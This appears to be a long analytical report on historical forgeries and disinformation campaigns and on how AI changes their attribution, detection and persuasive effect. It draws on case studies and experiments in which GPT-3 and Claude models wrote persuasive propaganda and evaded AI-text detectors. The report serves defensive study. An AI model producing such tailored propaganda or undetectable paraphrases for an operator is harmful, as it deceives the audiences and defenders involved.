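AI would have hurt attribution most. A literal translation from Russian helps an analyst identify who wrote a letter, just as language errors helped investigators connect Secondary Infektion to Russian speakers. In July 1984 the Olympic committees of 20 African and Asian countries received letters, supposedly from the Ku Klux Klan, threatening to kill their athletes at the Los Angeles games. According to *What's Old Is New Again*, the CIA concluded within about two weeks that the letters were Soviet. The letters had a hyphen in "Ku-Klux", which the Klan didn't use and which was gone when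 Soviet media later reported on them. A language model would have avoided the hyphen, as well as the letters' grammatical errors, which were typical of Slavic-language speakers.

The CIA had other grounds, though. Soviet media had picked up the story suspiciously quickly, and the FBI, which watched the Klan closely, knew that it had never targeted Asians or said anything about poorer countries taking part in the Olympics. Schoen and Lamb report that the grammar wasn't enough for certainty, and that an FBI source inside the KGB, who had helped produce the letters, confirmed where they came from. An assessor estimating how AI affects attribution therefore needs to know whether the defender has such a source, which most newspapers and small governments don't.

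### Recognising AI output

AI-made pictures, recordings and text might have faults of their own, but people are poor at spotting them. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* (2024), from the American think tank CSIS, reports an experiment in which nearly 1,300 North Americans tried to tell authentic media from synthetic media made with publicly available tools. They were right 51.2 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. They scored 49 per cent on images, 51 on silent video, 54 on audio and 55 on video with sound. Only 10.7 per cent recognised the most convincing synthetic picture as synthetic. Epoch AI's December 2026 figure of 54 per cent for pictures from newer image generators suggests that practice hasn't helped much.

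Participants did worse on recordings in languages they didn't speak. Forgeries often target people abroad, so a fake recording of an American official would be harder to detect in Jakarta than in Chicago. The State Department made a similar point about text in 1983, when it wrote that audiences elsewhere might not notice faults in English.

The participants had only the clip to go on, but an editor can also ask where the recording came from, whether the minister was in the city that day and what the minister's office says. The experiment is good evidence that looking and listening no longer work as a check. It doesn't measure how often a newsroom using all six checks would be fooled.

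Detection software also makes mistakes. OpenAI released a tool for recognising AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July. In the company's own tests, it caught 26 per cent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. Later detectors do better, but when fakes are rare, even a good detector can flag more real items than fake ones. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 95 per cent of AI-made pictures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of real ones. If a newsroom receives 1,000 pictures, 10 of them AI-made, the detector flags about 29, of which about 20 are real photographs. The newsroom can use the flags to decide which pictures to investigate first, but a flag alone is not enough to call a picture fake.

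A detector also tests whether a model wrote a document, when the question is whether the named author sent it. An AI-generated image is a forgery if someone presents it as a photograph, but a letter drafted by a model may be genuine, because ministers' staff use language models too. A human forger's letter would pass the detector. As more officials draft with AI, signs of AI in a text will become weaker evidence about who sent it.

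The more useful new giveaways come from operators who publish a model's output without reading it. They may publish their instructions to the model too, as happened at the fake news site DC Weekly. An instruction to slant a story is better evidence of intent than a misspelling. But leaked prompts, like the refusal messages that Twitter accounts posted in 2023, expose only operators who publish in bulk without checking.

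AI also weakens the check that has so far held up best, asking the supposed author. CSIS notes that people increasingly dismiss authentic recordings as AI-generated, especially around elections and in the war between Israel and Hamas. A denial is informative only if people who did say the thing usually admit it or stay quiet. If everyone caught on tape claims the tape is AI-generated, an honest denial becomes harder to believe.

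### The Niger uranium papers

Crude mistakes don't expose a forgery if the people who could recognise them never see it. The Niger papers were about half a dozen letters and other communications in which officials of Niger and Iraq seemed to arrange a sale of uranium. An American intelligence estimate before the Iraq war mentioned reports of a deal for up to 500 tons of yellowcake (processed uranium ore) but said it could not confirm them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the papers were the main evidence for these claims, which the State Department's intelligence bureau called "highly dubious" in its dissent.

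In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, President George W. Bush said that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. *Bush Administration Claims vs. Facts*, from Leading to War, a website critical of the war, traces the claim to forged papers that had reached the US embassy in Italy. Bush attributed the claim to the British government, which maintained that it had other intelligence, so it is disputed how much his statement owed to the forgery.

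The CIA received the papers from the State Department only on 7 February, ten days after the speech, and in translation. According to a declassified chronology published by the Justice Department, which cites a CIA paper, errors of format and grammar in the original documents were key forensic clues, but the translation did not preserve them. Machine translation creates the same risk today. A model asked for fluent English will tend to produce it whether or not the original was fluent, so an analyst who reads only the English loses the language check, perhaps without noticing.

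The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes, had been asking for the papers for months before the United States handed them over in February, according to Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*. The team under Jacques Baute, who ran the IAEA's work on Iraq, saw within a few hours that they were fake. A letter dated 10 October 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, and it was written on paper from Niger's military government of the 1980s. Sources told CNN (2003) that the president's signature on another letter looked "childlike". A senior IAEA official told Prospect that someone using Google could have spotted some of the errors. The inspectors also compared the format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security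 Council in a speech reported by VOA.

On 7 March, 13 days before the invasion began, ElBaradei told the Council that the papers were "not authentic", as quoted in Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*. Four days later, the CIA's internal memo *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted the finding and noted that the United States had expressed concern about the papers' veracity when it supplied them. An American official who had reviewed the papers said "We fell for it" in a newspaper report reposted by Global Policy Forum.

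A language model would have given the forger the right foreign minister's name in seconds. The inspectors might then have needed days instead of hours to detect the forgery, although they would still have had real signatures to compare. But the papers had already had most of their effect on the case for war before any inspector saw them, so better workmanship could have added little. The large delays came from getting the originals to people who had something to compare them with.

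### Exposed forgeries that stayed in use

Forgeries often stayed in use after they were detected, and even after they were debunked. In December 1974 the State Department sent its posts an airgram, a message sent by air mail, listing the economic information it wanted for the coming year. Forgers altered it into Airgram A-8950, which told recipients to find out how to bribe European officials. In late 1976, when Americans were still dealing with revelations that their companies had bribed foreign governments, someone calling himself "Robert Pont" sent the forgery to Luns at NATO and to several West European governments.

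London's *Sunday Times* reported the allegations in November and said they were based on a forgery. The Soviet news agency TASS then reported the *Sunday Times* article but left out the forgery, so the debunking had given it a respectable British newspaper to cite. According to the 1982 report in the Reagan Library folder, American officials counted the airgram as a Soviet success despite its faint photocopying, uncapitalised titles and slashes where an American typist would have used parentheses.

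The forged Luns letter of 1978 followed the same pattern. It claimed that Belgium's defence ministry was listing journalists opposed to the neutron bomb. NATO immediately called it a forgery, and a trade newsletter printed NATO's position in June. *De Nieuwe* published the letter in July without mentioning NATO's denial, and a Dutch daily repeated *De Nieuwe*'s story in August. The covering letter closely resembled the one sent with the airgram, which helped analysts connect the two forgeries, but readers of the Dutch paper had no way to know about the resemblance.

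FM 30-31B, too, had its greatest success after it was exposed in Bangkok. The State Department believed that a forgery gained credibility once it was printed, and that people went on accepting it because of their prejudices. Another, simpler reason is that readers of the next replay had often not seen the correction. AI makes this worse in one respect, because a model can reword and translate an exposed forgery for a new country with very little effort. But searching for earlier versions has also become much easier, at least for editors who choose to look.

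### The Active Measures Working Group

The United States responded with the Active Measures Working Group, the interagency body that published the State Department's notes. Dennis Kux, a career diplomat, set it up in 1981 and ran it until January 1984. It had no budget of its own and fewer than 20 part-time members. Under its "Report-Analyze-Publicize" method, American posts abroad sent in suspect documents, specialists examined them, and the group published what it could prove. It also sent teams abroad to brief intelligence services and journalists.

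The group's standards were strict, partly because a TASS official had embarrassed Kux on the facts at an early press conference. After that, Kux wanted evidence good enough to "get a grand jury indictment". Kathleen Bailey, who led the group from 1986, recalled that members often knew a story was Soviet but said nothing because they couldn't prove it.

A 1983 case shows why the caution was sensible. The group correctly announced that a tape of Ronald Reagan talking to Margaret Thatcher was a fake. Members nearly told a CBS journalist that the Soviets had made it, but held back because the target seemed to be Thatcher. The following January, the British punk band Crass admitted making it in a recording studio. Far more people can fake a conversation now than in 1983, so an analyst who assumes that a good fake must come from a state will be wrong more often.

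Politics also limited what the group exposed. Schoen and Lamb describe a forged transcript of a meeting between the US defence secretary and the Saudi government, which they attribute to Israel. Kux recalled that when the group prepared a statement, officials told it to "go away and shut up". Lists of exposed forgeries therefore leave out cases that nobody could prove and some that officials did not want exposed.

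The evidence that debunking worked is weaker than the group's reputation suggests. The best evidence comes from the Klan letters. The United States told the threatened countries that the letters were Soviet forgeries, and none withdrew its athletes. But nobody knows whether any would have withdrawn if they hadn't been told. The attorney general publicly denounced the letters only as the games were ending, so private reassurance must have mattered more than publicity, if either did.

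The most famous success was the Soviet retreat over the claim that the US military had created AIDS. The story ran in 80 countries in 1987 despite years of American protests. In August the group published a detailed rebuttal, and in October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, complained about it angrily to the US secretary of state, George Shultz. Within days Moscow promised to disavow the story. Romerstein said that the effect was "as if a faucet was turned off". *What's Old Is New Again* adds that Washington had also threatened to end joint AIDS research, which Soviet scientists needed, and Gorbachev wanted better relations anyway. The rebuttal probably helped by making the story damaging to its sponsor, but there is no comparable evidence that it changed the minds of people who already believed it.

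The group's briefings had a more direct effect on at least one editor. An Austrian publication that received a forged document asked the US embassy about it before printing anything, and the Austrian press then reported the incident as an example of disinformation. Schoen and Lamb credit the group, among others, with making journalists more careful, but acknowledge that nobody measured foreign opinion before and after its work.

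Exposure didn't stop the Soviets from making more forgeries. The group's count of detected forgeries rose from 4 in 1980 to 7 in 1981, 9 in 1982 and 12 in 1983. Some of the increase must have come from better reporting, since posts abroad now had orders to look for forgeries. Schoen and Lamb credit the group with driving up Soviet spending on active measures, which some insiders thought had grown three- to fivefold by the end of the decade. The increase is weak evidence of the group's effect, because an organisation pleased with its results would also spend more.

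Historians disagree about whether the method would work now. *Formative Battles* (Ward, Pierson and Beyer, 2019) judges Cold War countermeasures largely inapplicable because the internet removed shared sources of information and increased the number of people spreading it. *What's Old Is New Again* argues that the group's three steps are still sound but now have to happen in near real time. Volume looks like the bigger difficulty. The group dealt with about a dozen forgeries in its busiest early year, while Secondary Infektion alone planted some 40 images a year without help from language models. Analysts can use AI to speed up routine checks, such as comparing formats and looking up ministers. They would still have to wait for the supposed author to answer and for evidence about the sponsor, so they would need to choose which forgeries to investigate first. It would be sensible to start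 with those already repeated by an outlet outside the sponsor's control.

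## What effects forgeries had, and how anyone can tell

When an outlet outside the sponsor's control repeats a forgery, the forgery is spreading, but that doesn't show that anyone believed it or did anything differently because of it. Claims about effects often mix these up. The people who run operations have a motive to do so, and KGB officers often exaggerated their successes to their superiors in Moscow, according to *What's Old Is New Again*. An assessor should keep four outcomes apart:

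| Outcome | Evidence for it | Weaker evidence that people often use |
|---|---|---|
| Publication: an outlet carried the forgery or its claim | A copy of the article, with a note of who controlled the outlet | A total that includes the sponsor's own outlets |
| Reach: how many people saw it | Circulation, clicks, or records of what appeared in people's feeds | The number of countries |
| Belief: how many people accepted it who hadn't before | Surveys of the same people before and after, or a comparison with similar people who never saw it | One survey, years later |
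| A changed decision or vote | Minutes, diaries or testimony that give the forgery as a reason; votes of people known to have seen it | A decision that came soon after the forgery |

The evidence gets scarcer towards the bottom of the table, where most of the harm an assessor cares about occurs. An operation can also skip the first two rows. For example, a minister may act on a forged letter that no newspaper printed.

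### The Zinoviev letter

In January 1924 Ramsay MacDonald formed Britain's first Labour government, which had no majority and relied on Liberal votes. It recognised the Soviet Union and negotiated treaties with it that the Conservatives fiercely opposed. On 8 October it lost a vote in the House of Commons after dropping the prosecution of a communist editor, and MacDonald called an election for 29 October.

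Two days after that defeat, the Foreign Office received a copy of a letter dated 15 September. In it Grigory Zinoviev, head of the Communist International (Moscow's organisation for directing communist parties abroad), seemed to scold British communists for lacking fervour and tell them to mobilise sympathisers in the Labour Party. The copy came from a British intelligence agent in Riga. According to The Independent's *Official*, the intelligence services made no effort to authenticate it but sent it round Whitehall with a note calling its authenticity "undoubted".

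Historians now agree that the Zinoviev letter was a forgery, but not on who made it. Gill Bennett, then the Foreign Office's chief historian, investigated in 1998 with access to British and Soviet files. She thought the most likely forgers were White Russians, émigré opponents of the Bolsheviks, who were angry about the treaties and had a forgery ring. Alistair Lexden (2024), a historian of the Conservative Party, names a man called Pokrovsky as the likely forger. In the 1960s an émigré's widow said she had watched her husband and his friends forge it in Berlin. Nobody has seen an original, as The Spectator's *The Zinoviev Letter* points out, so nobody can do the usual checks on the paper and signature.

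It is also unclear who leaked it. Bennett's suspects included intelligence officers, people close to the Conservatives, and a Foreign Office official with debts from currency speculation.

The *Daily Mail* published the letter on 25 October, four days before the vote, under the headline "Civil War Plot by Socialists' Masters". The paper sold nearly two million copies and shared the text with other newspapers, according to Lexden. Zinoviev denied writing the letter on 27 October, pointing out that it gave the wrong name for the organisation and that he had been on holiday on the day he supposedly signed it. His denial had little effect, since he would presumably have denied a genuine letter too.

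Publication and reach are therefore well documented. Belief is harder, because opinion polling did not reach Britain until the late 1930s. What remains is the result:

| Party | Share of vote, 1923 | Share of vote, 1924 | Seats, 1923 | Seats, 1924 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 38.0% | 46.8% | 258 | 412 |
| Labour | 30.7% | 33.3% | 191 | 151 |
| Liberal | 29.7% | 17.8% | 158 | 40 |

Labour, the letter's target, won about a million more votes than the year before. That doesn't prove the letter did no harm, because Labour also ran 87 more candidates and turnout rose by almost six points. The Liberals collapsed, and Lexden argues that the letter helped drive their nervous supporters to the Conservatives.

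The Liberals lost many voters even where they still had a candidate. In seats where all three parties stood both times, the Liberal share fell from 34.7 to 24.0 per cent, according to the Liberal Democrat History Group. The party's decision to fight only 339 of the 615 seats therefore doesn't fully explain its lower vote.

The letter is only one possible reason for Labour's defeat. The Conservatives had dropped the tariff plans that split them in 1923. The Liberals were short of money and had just kept Labour in office for nine months. Not Even Past, a history site, notes that the Conservatives were calling Labour leaders dupes of Moscow before the letter appeared, and argues that the letter contributed to the defeat by seeming to prove the charge.

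The Conservatives won 412 seats and needed 308 for a majority. They took 161 seats from Labour and the Liberals combined, so the Zinoviev letter would have had to decide 105 of these, about two-thirds, to give them their majority. In *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter* (Engelsberg Ideas), Bennett concludes that the Conservatives "were always going to win" and that the letter damaged Labour without causing its defeat. MacDonald wasn't surprised by the result. The letter may still have made the majority larger, but nobody can say by how much.

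The letter's effect on policy is just as hard to separate from the election's. The new Conservative government did not proceed with the Soviet treaties, according to the University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter*. But the Conservatives had opposed the treaties before anyone had seen the letter, and would very likely have dropped them anyway.

There is better evidence for the letter's effect on the losing side. For years Labour supporters blamed it for their defeat, and MPs or newspapers have brought it up in every decade since. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought this excuse delayed reforms the party needed. If so, some of the forgery's harm came through people who knew or suspected it was fake.

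### The Soviet AIDS campaign

The KGB's claim that the American military had made AIDS began with one forged letter. According to the history site Bunk, it appeared on 17 July 1983 on the front page of the *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that was a Soviet front. The letter, attributed to an unnamed "well-known American scientist and anthropologist", called AIDS a Defense Department weapon and claimed that Washington was about to move its experiments, which had gone out of control, to poorer countries. The story had the research moving to Pakistan so that the threat would feel close to Indian readers.

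The *Patriot* article did not produce the reaction the KGB wanted, and two years passed before the next attempt, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023). On 7 September 1985 the KGB told the Bulgarian intelligence service that it was running a series of measures on AIDS. The aim, in a translation published by the History News Network, was to "create a favorable opinion for us abroad" by blaming the disease on secret American weapons research. The mainstream Soviet press then reported the *Patriot* story as fact, without mentioning that it rested on an anonymous letter.

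This time the campaign had a named scientist, Jakob Segal, a retired biophysicist in East Germany. His 52-page booklet claimed that the US military had joined two natural viruses in a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Segal said the military had tested the resulting virus on prisoners, who carried it to New York after their release. The theory was wrong, but editors could now cite a booklet instead of a letter.

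For a long time there was little hard evidence that the Stasi, East Germany's security service, had taken part in the AIDS disinformation campaign, and some people doubted it, according to the podcast site Historical Blindness. Documents from the archives of Bulgaria's secret police later supplied much of the missing evidence, and the historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring published a detailed study of the Stasi's role. Historians have since disagreed about how large that role was. Kramer, in *Lessons From Operation "Denver," the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, an interview with Selvage, accepts that the KGB started the campaign and brought in the Stasi early, but asks whether the Stasi later took the lead. The Soviet news agency Novosti and other Soviet-bloc services also took part, according to the Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*.

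The answer matters for a baseline because it determines how many people the campaign needed. A language model could have written the 1983 letter and much of Segal's booklet, but it could not have supplied a retired professor willing to give interviews or a news agency with offices abroad.

From mid-1986 Segal's claims spread widely in Africa, partly through letters that the KGB probably wrote to newspapers. That October the *Sunday Express*, a conservative British tabloid, led its front page with the story, and an international news wire carried it. By 1987 the story had appeared in major outlets in 80 countries and 30 languages.

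These figures, which writers on disinformation often quote, measure publication. They don't show how many people read the story, or how many outlets printed it as fact and how many as a Soviet allegation. The *Sunday Express* is better evidence of success than the *Patriot* because Moscow had no control over the *Sunday Express*.

Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn reported in 2005 that about a quarter of 500 African Americans they surveyed believed a government laboratory had produced AIDS. The belief has also lasted in South Africa, where Hogg, Nkala and colleagues (2017), in *Conspiracy beliefs and knowledge about HIV origins among adolescents in Soweto*, were concerned that conspiracy theories might still be hindering HIV prevention and treatment.

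Belief in these theories had causes besides the KGB. African Americans already had reason to suspect the government, because the US Public Health Service had enrolled 600 Black men in a study of untreated syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, on a false promise of free care. The press exposed the study in 1972, eleven years before the *Patriot* letter. Hogg and colleagues trace the theories in South Africa to that country's period of AIDS denialism.

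No survey measured belief that AIDS was man-made before the campaign, and one hardly could have, because doctors had only identified the disease in 1981. A historian could still compare places where newspapers ran the story heavily in 1986 and 1987 with similar places where they didn't, and see whether belief later differed. If it didn't, the story probably gave people a new version of something they already thought.

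### Russian tweets and the 2016 election

Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, told Congress in 1985 that Soviet active measures were generally an annoyance, but that in a close election they could "spell all the difference". The 2016 American presidential election was close, and researchers had kinds of data that nobody had in 1924.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the vote. The polling company YouGov recorded how they voted. The researchers also collected the posts that had appeared in each person's feed, to check whether people who had received more Russian posts changed their minds more. The Agency's staff mostly didn't forge documents, so the study is more relevant to mass posting than to letters like Zinoviev's.

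Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million Americans had at least one of the Agency's posts in their feeds during the eight months before the election. But one per cent of the respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and ten per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, the median respondent received no Russian posts. The average was about 4 a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

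People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. If the aim was to win votes for Donald Trump, the posts mostly went to people who were going to vote for him anyway.

The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's views on eight policy issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their votes. A small study can miss a real effect, so they also calculated how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 attitude measures, they could rule out anything above 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between respondents. For votes, the best estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

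To win, Hillary Clinton needed Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and the widest of those margins was Wisconsin's, at 0.77 points. (Eady and colleagues describe Wisconsin as Trump's narrowest win, but Michigan's margin was smaller.) The 0.78-point figure applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21 per cent of American adults. If they voted as often as everyone else, and each person who switched moved the margin by two votes, the effect on the whole electorate was at most about 0.33 points. That is less than half of what she needed in Wisconsin, so it would not have changed the result unless the posts worked much better there than elsewhere.

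The study was observational, so something else associated with heavy exposure may have hidden an effect. One per cent of the sample is about 15 people, and a finding that depends so heavily on them could have come out differently with another 15. The data cover posts on Twitter but not Facebook, which estimated that 126 million of its users might have seen Russian state content over two years. They also don't cover the emails that Russian intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked.

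Eady and colleagues also raise the possibility of second-order effects, which come from the reaction to an operation. Americans argued about Russian interference for years. That argument could have made people lose faith in elections even if they never saw a Russian post, and this study would not count them as affected. Something similar happened to Labour after 1924. Second-order effects also complicate debunking, because a warning that exaggerates an operation can cause some of the harm the operation was meant to cause.

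### Why a few cases dominate

The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is probably the most harmful forgery of the twentieth century. It purports to be a record of secret meetings at which Jewish leaders planned to rule the world. A Russian newspaper first published it in 1903, and translations spread across Europe and the United States after the Russian Revolution.

In August 1921 Philip Graves, a correspondent for *The Times* of London, showed that the forgers had copied much of the text from an 1864 French satire by Maurice Joly, which attacked Napoleon III and had nothing to do with Jews. Graves printed matching passages from the two works, which are very strong evidence of copying.

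Exposure as a forgery did not stop the *Protocols* from spreading. Henry Ford's newspaper had promoted them since 1920 and continued to do so, and the Nazis later used them as propaganda and in schools. Adolf Hitler argued in *Mein Kampf* that a liberal newspaper's insistence that they were forged was the best proof that they were genuine. Hamas cited them in its 1988 founding charter.

European antisemitism was centuries old when the *Protocols* appeared in 1903, and the Nazis would surely have persecuted Jews without them. But the forgery gave people in dozens of countries, who hated Jews for different reasons, a single story to share. Even if it was responsible for only a tiny fraction of the harm its readers did, it could have caused more harm than all the other forgeries in this record combined.

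Cases like this make averages unreliable. Suppose a service makes 100 forgeries, of which 99 persuade 1,000 people each and one persuades 10 million. The mean is about 101,000 people per forgery, while the median is 1,000. If an assessor can study only 20 forgeries, chosen at random, there is an 80% chance that the sample will miss the most persuasive one. The assessor will then report an average of 1,000, which is about a hundred times too low. If the sample includes it, the average will be about 501,000, which is about five times too high.

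A long run of failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because large cases may be rare. Secondary Infektion planted about 250 images, which got almost no engagement. If each forgery independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a large case, a run of 250 would produce none 78 per cent of the time.

Published case records usually overstate the typical effect, because historians write about the famous forgeries. An assessor should give the typical effect and the chance of a very large one as separate figures. The second will be mostly guesswork, and readers couldn't see that if it were averaged into the first.

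The measured effect of a forgery also depends on how long an assessor follows it. An assessor who stopped a year after the *Patriot* letter would have recorded a failure. FM 30-31B, the forged Army manual, had little effect until a murder three years after it appeared.

### Prior belief and the forger's skill

The State Department claimed in 1983 that an audience's prior beliefs often matter as much as the forger's skill. The claim is highly relevant to AI, which mostly improves skill. To test it, an assessor needs cases where one of the two stayed the same while the other changed.

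The forged manual FM 30-31B attracted little attention in Bangkok in 1976 but caused a stir in Italy in 1978. The text was the same, so the forgers' skill can't explain the difference. By 1978 Aldo Moro had been murdered, and many Italians suspected that someone powerful was behind it. The manual had also surfaced in a Spanish newspaper this time rather than on an embassy notice board, which gave it a better start.

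Two clumsy forgeries suggest that a plausible story mattered more than careful execution. Airgram A-8950 was sloppily typed but succeeded at a time when real stories of American bribery made it easy to believe. The fake Mondale interview was full of misspellings and grammatical errors, and no newspaper used it, according to the 1982 report in the Reagan Library. Mondale, then vice president, had no obvious reason to insult the leaders of Israel and Egypt, as the interview had him do, while his government was trying to bring them together.

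Endless Mayfly is a larger sample. The same people used the same method to produce 135 fake articles, and three of the articles fooled mainstream outlets. The remaining explanations for which ones succeeded are topic, timing and luck.

The Zinoviev letter also fitted what people expected. British Online Archives' *The substance of the "Zinoviev Letter" . . . was a gross forgery* quotes Bennett as saying that Zinoviev "wrote letters like this all the time". Officials who had read his real letters had little reason to find this one odd.

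The State Department observed in its 1982 report that Soviet forgeries rarely invented anything new and instead made existing resentments worse. The forgers seem to have agreed. Ladislav Bittman, the Czechoslovak defector, described collecting intelligence on a society's divisions before deciding what to forge. Some were less careful. Laszlo Szabo, who defected from the Hungarian service, recalled being told in 1965 that a good idea for disinformation did not need any facts behind it.

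Analysts usually decide that an audience was receptive because it accepted the forgery, which makes the theory impossible to disprove. A fair test would have someone rate the audience's beliefs from newspapers or polls that predate the forgery, without knowing what happened next. The cases above haven't been tested this way, so they support the theory but don't settle it.

Prior belief also works in two directions. It makes people more likely to accept a forgery, but it leaves fewer people to persuade. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people in each group:

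| Group | Already believe the claim | Persuaded by the forgery, as a share of the rest | Newly persuaded | Believers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile to it | 50 | 1% | 10 | 60 |
| Undecided | 400 | 15% | 90 | 490 |
| Sympathetic | 900 | 50% | 50 | 950 |

The forgery changed the most minds among the undecided, but counting believers afterwards would make it seem to have worked best on the sympathetic group. Bittman deliberately targeted the undecided, whom he called "the agnostic middle", and ignored people with unshakable views. The Internet Research Agency's tweets mostly reached strong Republicans, which may be one reason Eady and colleagues found no effect.

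If the State Department was roughly right, improving a forgery adds little once it is good enough for its audience, which may not require much quality. But AI might make it easier to find out what an audience already suspects and to write a version for each group. An assessor who looked only at the quality of the documents would miss this uplift in targeting.

### Forgeries sent privately to officials

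In late 1978 or early 1979, selected members of the Belgian cabinet received an anonymous mailing containing a letter on US Air Force letterhead. In it, Colonel Allen P. Heard, head of the service's foreign liaison division, confirmed to Belgium's defence attaché in Washington that the Air Force would help move Chinese military advisers and light weapons to Zaire, and that more weapons could follow from West Germany and Britain.

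The subject was well chosen, because Zaire had been a Belgian colony and Belgian paratroopers had fought there in May 1978. The letter also supported a Soviet propaganda theme of the time, that the West and China were working together against liberation movements in Africa.

American analysts suggested two possible aims in the 1982 report. The letter may have been meant to make ministers reconsider Belgium's ties to NATO, or to get the Belgian government to publish it, which would have given it far more authority than a leak to a newspaper. The government was suspicious from the start, investigated and never released the letter.

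The operation achieved nothing by the first two measures in the table of outcomes, since nobody published the letter and only a few people saw it. Its results on the other two are less certain. The government as a whole didn't believe the letter, but that doesn't show what each minister thought, or whether one of them was a little cooler towards Washington at the next NATO meeting. Finding out would take cabinet minutes or private diaries, and even those might not mention it.

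The effects of other forgeries are less clear. In March 1978 someone presented a forged State Department telegram to the Greek parliament, supposedly showing that Washington favoured Turkey in its dispute with Greece. The 1982 report found no press coverage and no government inquiry. That could mean nobody took the telegram seriously, or that Greek politicians who already thought Washington favoured Turkey saw nothing to inquire about.

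A private forgery needs to convince far fewer people than a public one. If five ministers are making a decision and two are undecided, changing one mind may be enough, whereas a tabloid story has to persuade thousands of voters. The forged Niger papers influenced the case for the Iraq war while only officials had seen them. Expected harm per reader may therefore be much higher for private forgeries, which leave the least evidence.

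Officials who believe a forged private letter also have less reason to ask about it than the sceptical Belgians did. They might quietly act on it, so counts based on inquiries will tend to leave out the private forgeries that worked.

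## What AI-written propaganda has done in experiments and in real campaigns

Historians can seldom tell whether a better-written forgery would have persuaded more people, but experimenters can compare persuasiveness by showing AI-written propaganda to one random group and human-written propaganda to another. Because the experimenters also supply the audience, their results cover belief but not how people come to see the material. Real campaigns that have adopted AI provide plenty of evidence about output but very little about belief.

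### Single articles

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six short articles that investigators had traced to covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. The researchers gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing each article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and had it write three new versions of each. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults rated the main claims of four articles they had not read. They then read articles on the other two topics, some by propagandists and some by GPT-3, and rated those claims.

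| What respondents read on the topic | Agreed with the claim | Rise over reading nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% | – |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |
| GPT-3, all versions | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-3, without two versions that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-3, with better-written instructions | 46.4% | 22.0 points |
| GPT-3, with better instructions and the best of three versions | 52.7% | 28.3 points |

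Without human help, GPT-3 did 3.9 points worse than the propagandists. A little help from a fluent English speaker closed most of the gap. Only the versions in the last row did better than the originals, and that result overstates the model's performance because the researchers picked each best version after seeing how respondents had reacted to it. A propagandist would have to guess which version was most persuasive or pay for a survey to find out.

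The human articles were also a weak baseline. They contained typing and grammatical errors, and only 38.7 per cent of respondents found them trustworthy. Newer models write much better than GPT-3, but so do good human writers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which AI matched human experts at writing static text, so a single AI-written article may be hardly more persuasive than one by a competent human writer.

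The 23-point rise itself shouldn't be used to estimate real harm, because respondents had to read the article, nobody contradicted it, and they answered straight afterwards. Secondary Infektion's stories had none of these advantages, and almost nobody responded to them.

A forger also needs the text to pass as local, and local detail used to give foreign operations a lot of trouble. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, had 13 models write material for invented British campaigns, including false voting information for particular areas of London. In experiments with 2,340 people, participants failed to recognise the AI text more than half the time for almost every model released since 2022. Text from two of the models passed as human more often than text by the human writers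 did.

### Repeated messages

Most online campaigns repeat a claim many times. Troll farms often paste the same message into many accounts, but a model can reword it each time. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether the rewording persuades more people. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase messages that accounts had pasted repeatedly in two American campaigns, one about a stolen election and one about the covid pandemic. The paraphrases kept most of the meaning, and their vocabulary was 44 per cent more varied. In an experiment, 1,200 people saw pasted posts, paraphrased posts or control posts.

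Repeating the claims, whether in paraphrased or pasted posts, did not clearly raise belief in them across the whole sample. Paraphrased posts raised people's estimates of how many others agreed with the campaign's story by 1.7 on the study's scale. Pasted posts raised these estimates by 1.2, which could have been chance. The difference between the two effects is only 0.5, with a 95 per cent interval from about −1.0 to 2.0, so the experiment doesn't show that paraphrasing raises the estimates more than pasting does.

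Paraphrasing might still matter for other reasons. Participants were less willing to share pasted posts than control posts, but showed no clear reluctance to share paraphrased ones. AI-text detection software also failed to spot the paraphrases. An operator who rewords posts may therefore keep more of them online, a benefit that an experiment on persuasion would not measure.

### Conversations

Unlike a pasted post, a chatbot can answer objections. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with the kinds of video that campaigns use. In the first experiment, 5,198 people talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented students should qualify for lower college fees. The chatbot shifted views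 by 0.36 on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the shifts were 0.21 and 0.20. In a second experiment, a newer Claude model did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

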